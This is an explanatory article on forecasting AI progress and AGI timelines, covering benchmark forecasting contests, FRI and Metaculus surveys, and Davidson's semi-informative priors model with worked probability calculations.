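Forecasters can check predictions of benchmark scores much sooner than predictions of human-level AI. In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, set up a contest in which forecasters on the site Hypermind predicted the best scores on four benchmarks. He published the first results in *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022).

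| Benchmark | Median forecast for June 2022 | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (questions from 57 academic subjects) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 (recognising actions in videos) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 with altered images (resisting attempts to fool the system) | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The forecasters were close on the two vision tests but badly underestimated AI on mathematics, where they had not expected it to reach about 50% until 2025. The only score below the forecast was on altered images, which tested reliability under attack rather than ordinary ability.

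The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament produced similar errors in 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) brought together 169 people, including specialists in AI and other risks and "superforecasters" (people who had done unusually well in earlier forecasting contests). FRI later checked the short-term questions and calculated the probability each group had given to progress at least as fast as what occurred.

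| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

Both groups underestimated AI on all four questions, the superforecasters by more. Good forecasters often start from how fast things have usually changed, which may have misled them here. But better language models raised all four at once, so the results amount to perhaps one or two independent surprises rather than four.

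The tournaments provide little evidence about whether AI will become cheaper than people at whole jobs. A forecaster who underestimated AI progress on the MATH benchmark in 2022 could still correctly predict whether AI will become cheaper than plumbers.

### Newer forecasts of general AI

The FRI now regularly surveys a panel of experts and superforecasters. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports a median estimate of 80% that, before 2100, most panellists will agree AGI exists. If it arrives by then, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. To count as AGI, an AI has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation.

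The institute has warned that its median expert seems to be substantially underestimating progress, judging by recent benchmark results. The median also hides wide disagreement among the panel's experts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that in 2025 a quarter of them gave an 81% chance that by 2040 AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous problems in mathematics. Another quarter gave only 30%.

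A looser definition of AGI gives much earlier dates. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes a small October 2026 poll of 103 researchers by the publication Cybernews. The poll defined AGI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, and the definition didn't mention cost. About 22% said that AGI already exists, and another 24% expected it within two years.

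Forecast dates can also move later even as AI improves. On Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts anyone can submit, the median date for "weakly general AI" was around 2026 in the spring of 2023, shortly after GPT-4 came out. By July 2026 it had moved to August 2028. The date for a more demanding "first general AI system" was October 2032.

The question's wording may explain much of the delay. To count as weakly general, one system has to pass a particular kind of Turing test, solve language puzzles, do well on a school mathematics exam, and learn the old video game Montezuma's Revenge in under 100 hours of play. The contest that inspired the Turing test requirement has not taken place since 2019, and AI companies have little commercial reason to train a general model on Montezuma's Revenge. Forecasters therefore have to predict when somebody will run these tests as well as when AI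 could pass them. Still, Metaculus users who expected the question to resolve by 2026 will probably be wrong.

Metaculus has a longer record on narrower questions. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, reviewed 111 questions that Open Philanthropy had commissioned in 2019. Only 69 had resolved by June 2023, because some looked more than six years ahead. Forecasts over ten years or more are even harder to score. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, studied past attempts and found it difficult to learn much from them, partly because the predictions were often too vague to judge.

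### How much seventy years of failure should count

*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson 2021) assesses the strength of a common argument, that AI researchers will probably keep failing to build human-level AI because they have failed for seventy years. Davidson defines AGI as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person, at no greater cost. His estimates are therefore about when human labour will stop being cheaper than AI for nearly all desk work.

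He asks what someone should believe who knows only how long people have been trying and that they haven't succeeded. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) explains the idea as a series of trials, each with the same unknown chance of success. If a trial is one year of research, and the chance of success in the first year was 1/*N*, then after *n* failed years the chance for the next year is

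1 / (*N* + *n*)

Each failure lowers the estimate a little, because it suggests that the problem is harder than it might have been. The chance of another failure next year is (*N* + *n* − 1) / (*N* + *n*). Multiplying the chances of failure for *m* years in a row cancels most of the terms, and the chance of at least one success in that time is

*m* / (*N* + *n* + *m* − 1)

The field of AI began with a conference at Dartmouth College in 1956, 70 years ago. With Davidson's central estimate of 300 for *N*, the chance of AGI in the 17 years to 2043 is 17/386, or about 4.4%. The table shows the chance for other starting estimates, and what it would have been without any failures.

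| Chance in the first year | Chance over 17 years with no failures yet | Chance over 17 years after 70 failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 94% | 19% |
| 1/100 | 15% | 9.1% |
| 1/300 | 5.4% | 4.4% |
| 1/1,000 | 1.7% | 1.6% |

Seventy years of failure should lower the estimate of someone who expected AGI at once far more than that of someone who always thought it would take centuries. With *N* at 300, the failures lower the chance by less than a fifth, so almost all the doubt comes from the starting estimate. Someone who puts the chance well below 4% can't justify that mainly by the failures, and needs a reason to have thought in 1956 that AGI would take many hundreds of years.

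The first row uses the simplest rule for such problems, which Laplace devised to estimate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. Davidson rejects it because it implies a 91% chance of AGI within the first ten years of research, and ambitious projects rarely succeed so quickly. He prefers a chance of success in the first year between 1/1,000 and 1/100, based on several loose comparisons. One is a list of 11 major scientific and technological advances that took a median of 75 years. The list probably makes success look too easy, because it contains only projects that succeeded. Davidson calls all his arguments for this range fairly weak.

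### Counting research and computing instead of years

A year of AI research in 2026 involves far more people and computers than one in 1960, so it may be wrong to count the two years equally. Davidson also defines a trial as a fixed percentage increase in the total research done so far, or in the computing power used to develop the largest systems. Since both were growing quickly, the coming years would contain more trials than the same number of earlier years. These are his 2021 estimates of the chance of AGI by 2036.

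| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High | High, counting trials only from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar time | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| Research effort | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| Computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

The last column starts in 2000 because, on some estimates, that is roughly when computing power equal to a brain's became affordable. Failures before then may be little evidence of what is possible now. Davidson combined the methods, allowed some chance that AGI is impossible, and estimated an 8% probability of AGI by 2036, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%. His central estimate for 2100 was 20%.

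A simplified example shows how much the estimate depends on future growth in computing. Suppose each doubling of the computing used in the largest training run counts as one trial. That computing rose from about 10^6 FLOP for the Perceptron, a neural network of the late 1950s, to 5 × 10^26 for Grok 4, which is about 69 doublings, or roughly one a year. Recently it has grown 4.4-fold a year, or just over two doublings. If that continued until 2043, there would be 36 more trials, and with *N* still at 300 the chance of AGI by then would be 8.9%, twice the figure when each calendar year counts as a trial.

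But such growth may become too expensive to continue. If spending on the largest run stopped growing after about six years and computing power per dollar then improved by 40% a year, there would be only about 18 trials by 2043. The chance would be 4.7%, barely more than when counting years.

A commenter on a LessWrong copy of *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines* called the approach useless because AI research had no clear first trial whose chance of success would help estimate the chances of later ones. Davidson agrees that a constant chance of success is unrealistic. He also tried models in which researchers have to complete several steps in order. These gave much lower chances in the early years, but after a few decades their results were within a factor of two of the simple model's. He concludes that the choice of inputs matters more than the form of the model, and the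 inputs are largely guesses.

### Adding what is known about AI today

The method deliberately ignores how capable AI has become. The only fact it uses about AI progress is that AGI doesn't exist yet, so its estimate in 2026 would be the same whether the best program could write software or only play draughts. In 2021 Davidson thought this made his short-term estimates too high, because AI was then so far from general. The models of 2026 can do much more, so it may now make the estimates too low.

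Bayes' rule lets us add the missing evidence by converting the probability into odds, multiplying them by how many times more likely the evidence is if AGI arrives by 2043 than if it doesn't, and converting back. A probability of 4.4% is odds of 17 to 369.

| How many times more likely the evidence is if AGI arrives by 2043 | Resulting chance |
|---|---|
| 1/11 | 0.4% |
| 1 (no bearing on the question) | 4.4% |
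| 3 | 12% |
| 10 | 32% |
| 22 | 50% |

Moving from 4.4% to the 0.4% of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders requires believing that today's AI would be 11 times less likely if AGI were coming by 2043 than if it were not. That is hard to defend when models already do some professional work for less than people charge. Moving from 4.4% to the 50% that researchers gave for 2042 requires evidence that is 22 times more likely if AGI is coming than if it is not, which is also a strong claim. AI's failures on freelance projects and the slow progress of robots both count against that claim, although robots matter less here because Davidson's definition of AGI covers only cognitive work.

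Nobody can measure these ratios, and it is easy to exaggerate them by counting the same evidence twice. High scores in mathematics, coding and science partly reflect the same improvements in language models. Treating them as three separate pieces of evidence, each three times more likely if AGI is coming than if it isn't, would multiply the odds by 27 and raise the chance from 4.4% to 55%. If they are one piece of evidence, the chance should rise only to 12%.
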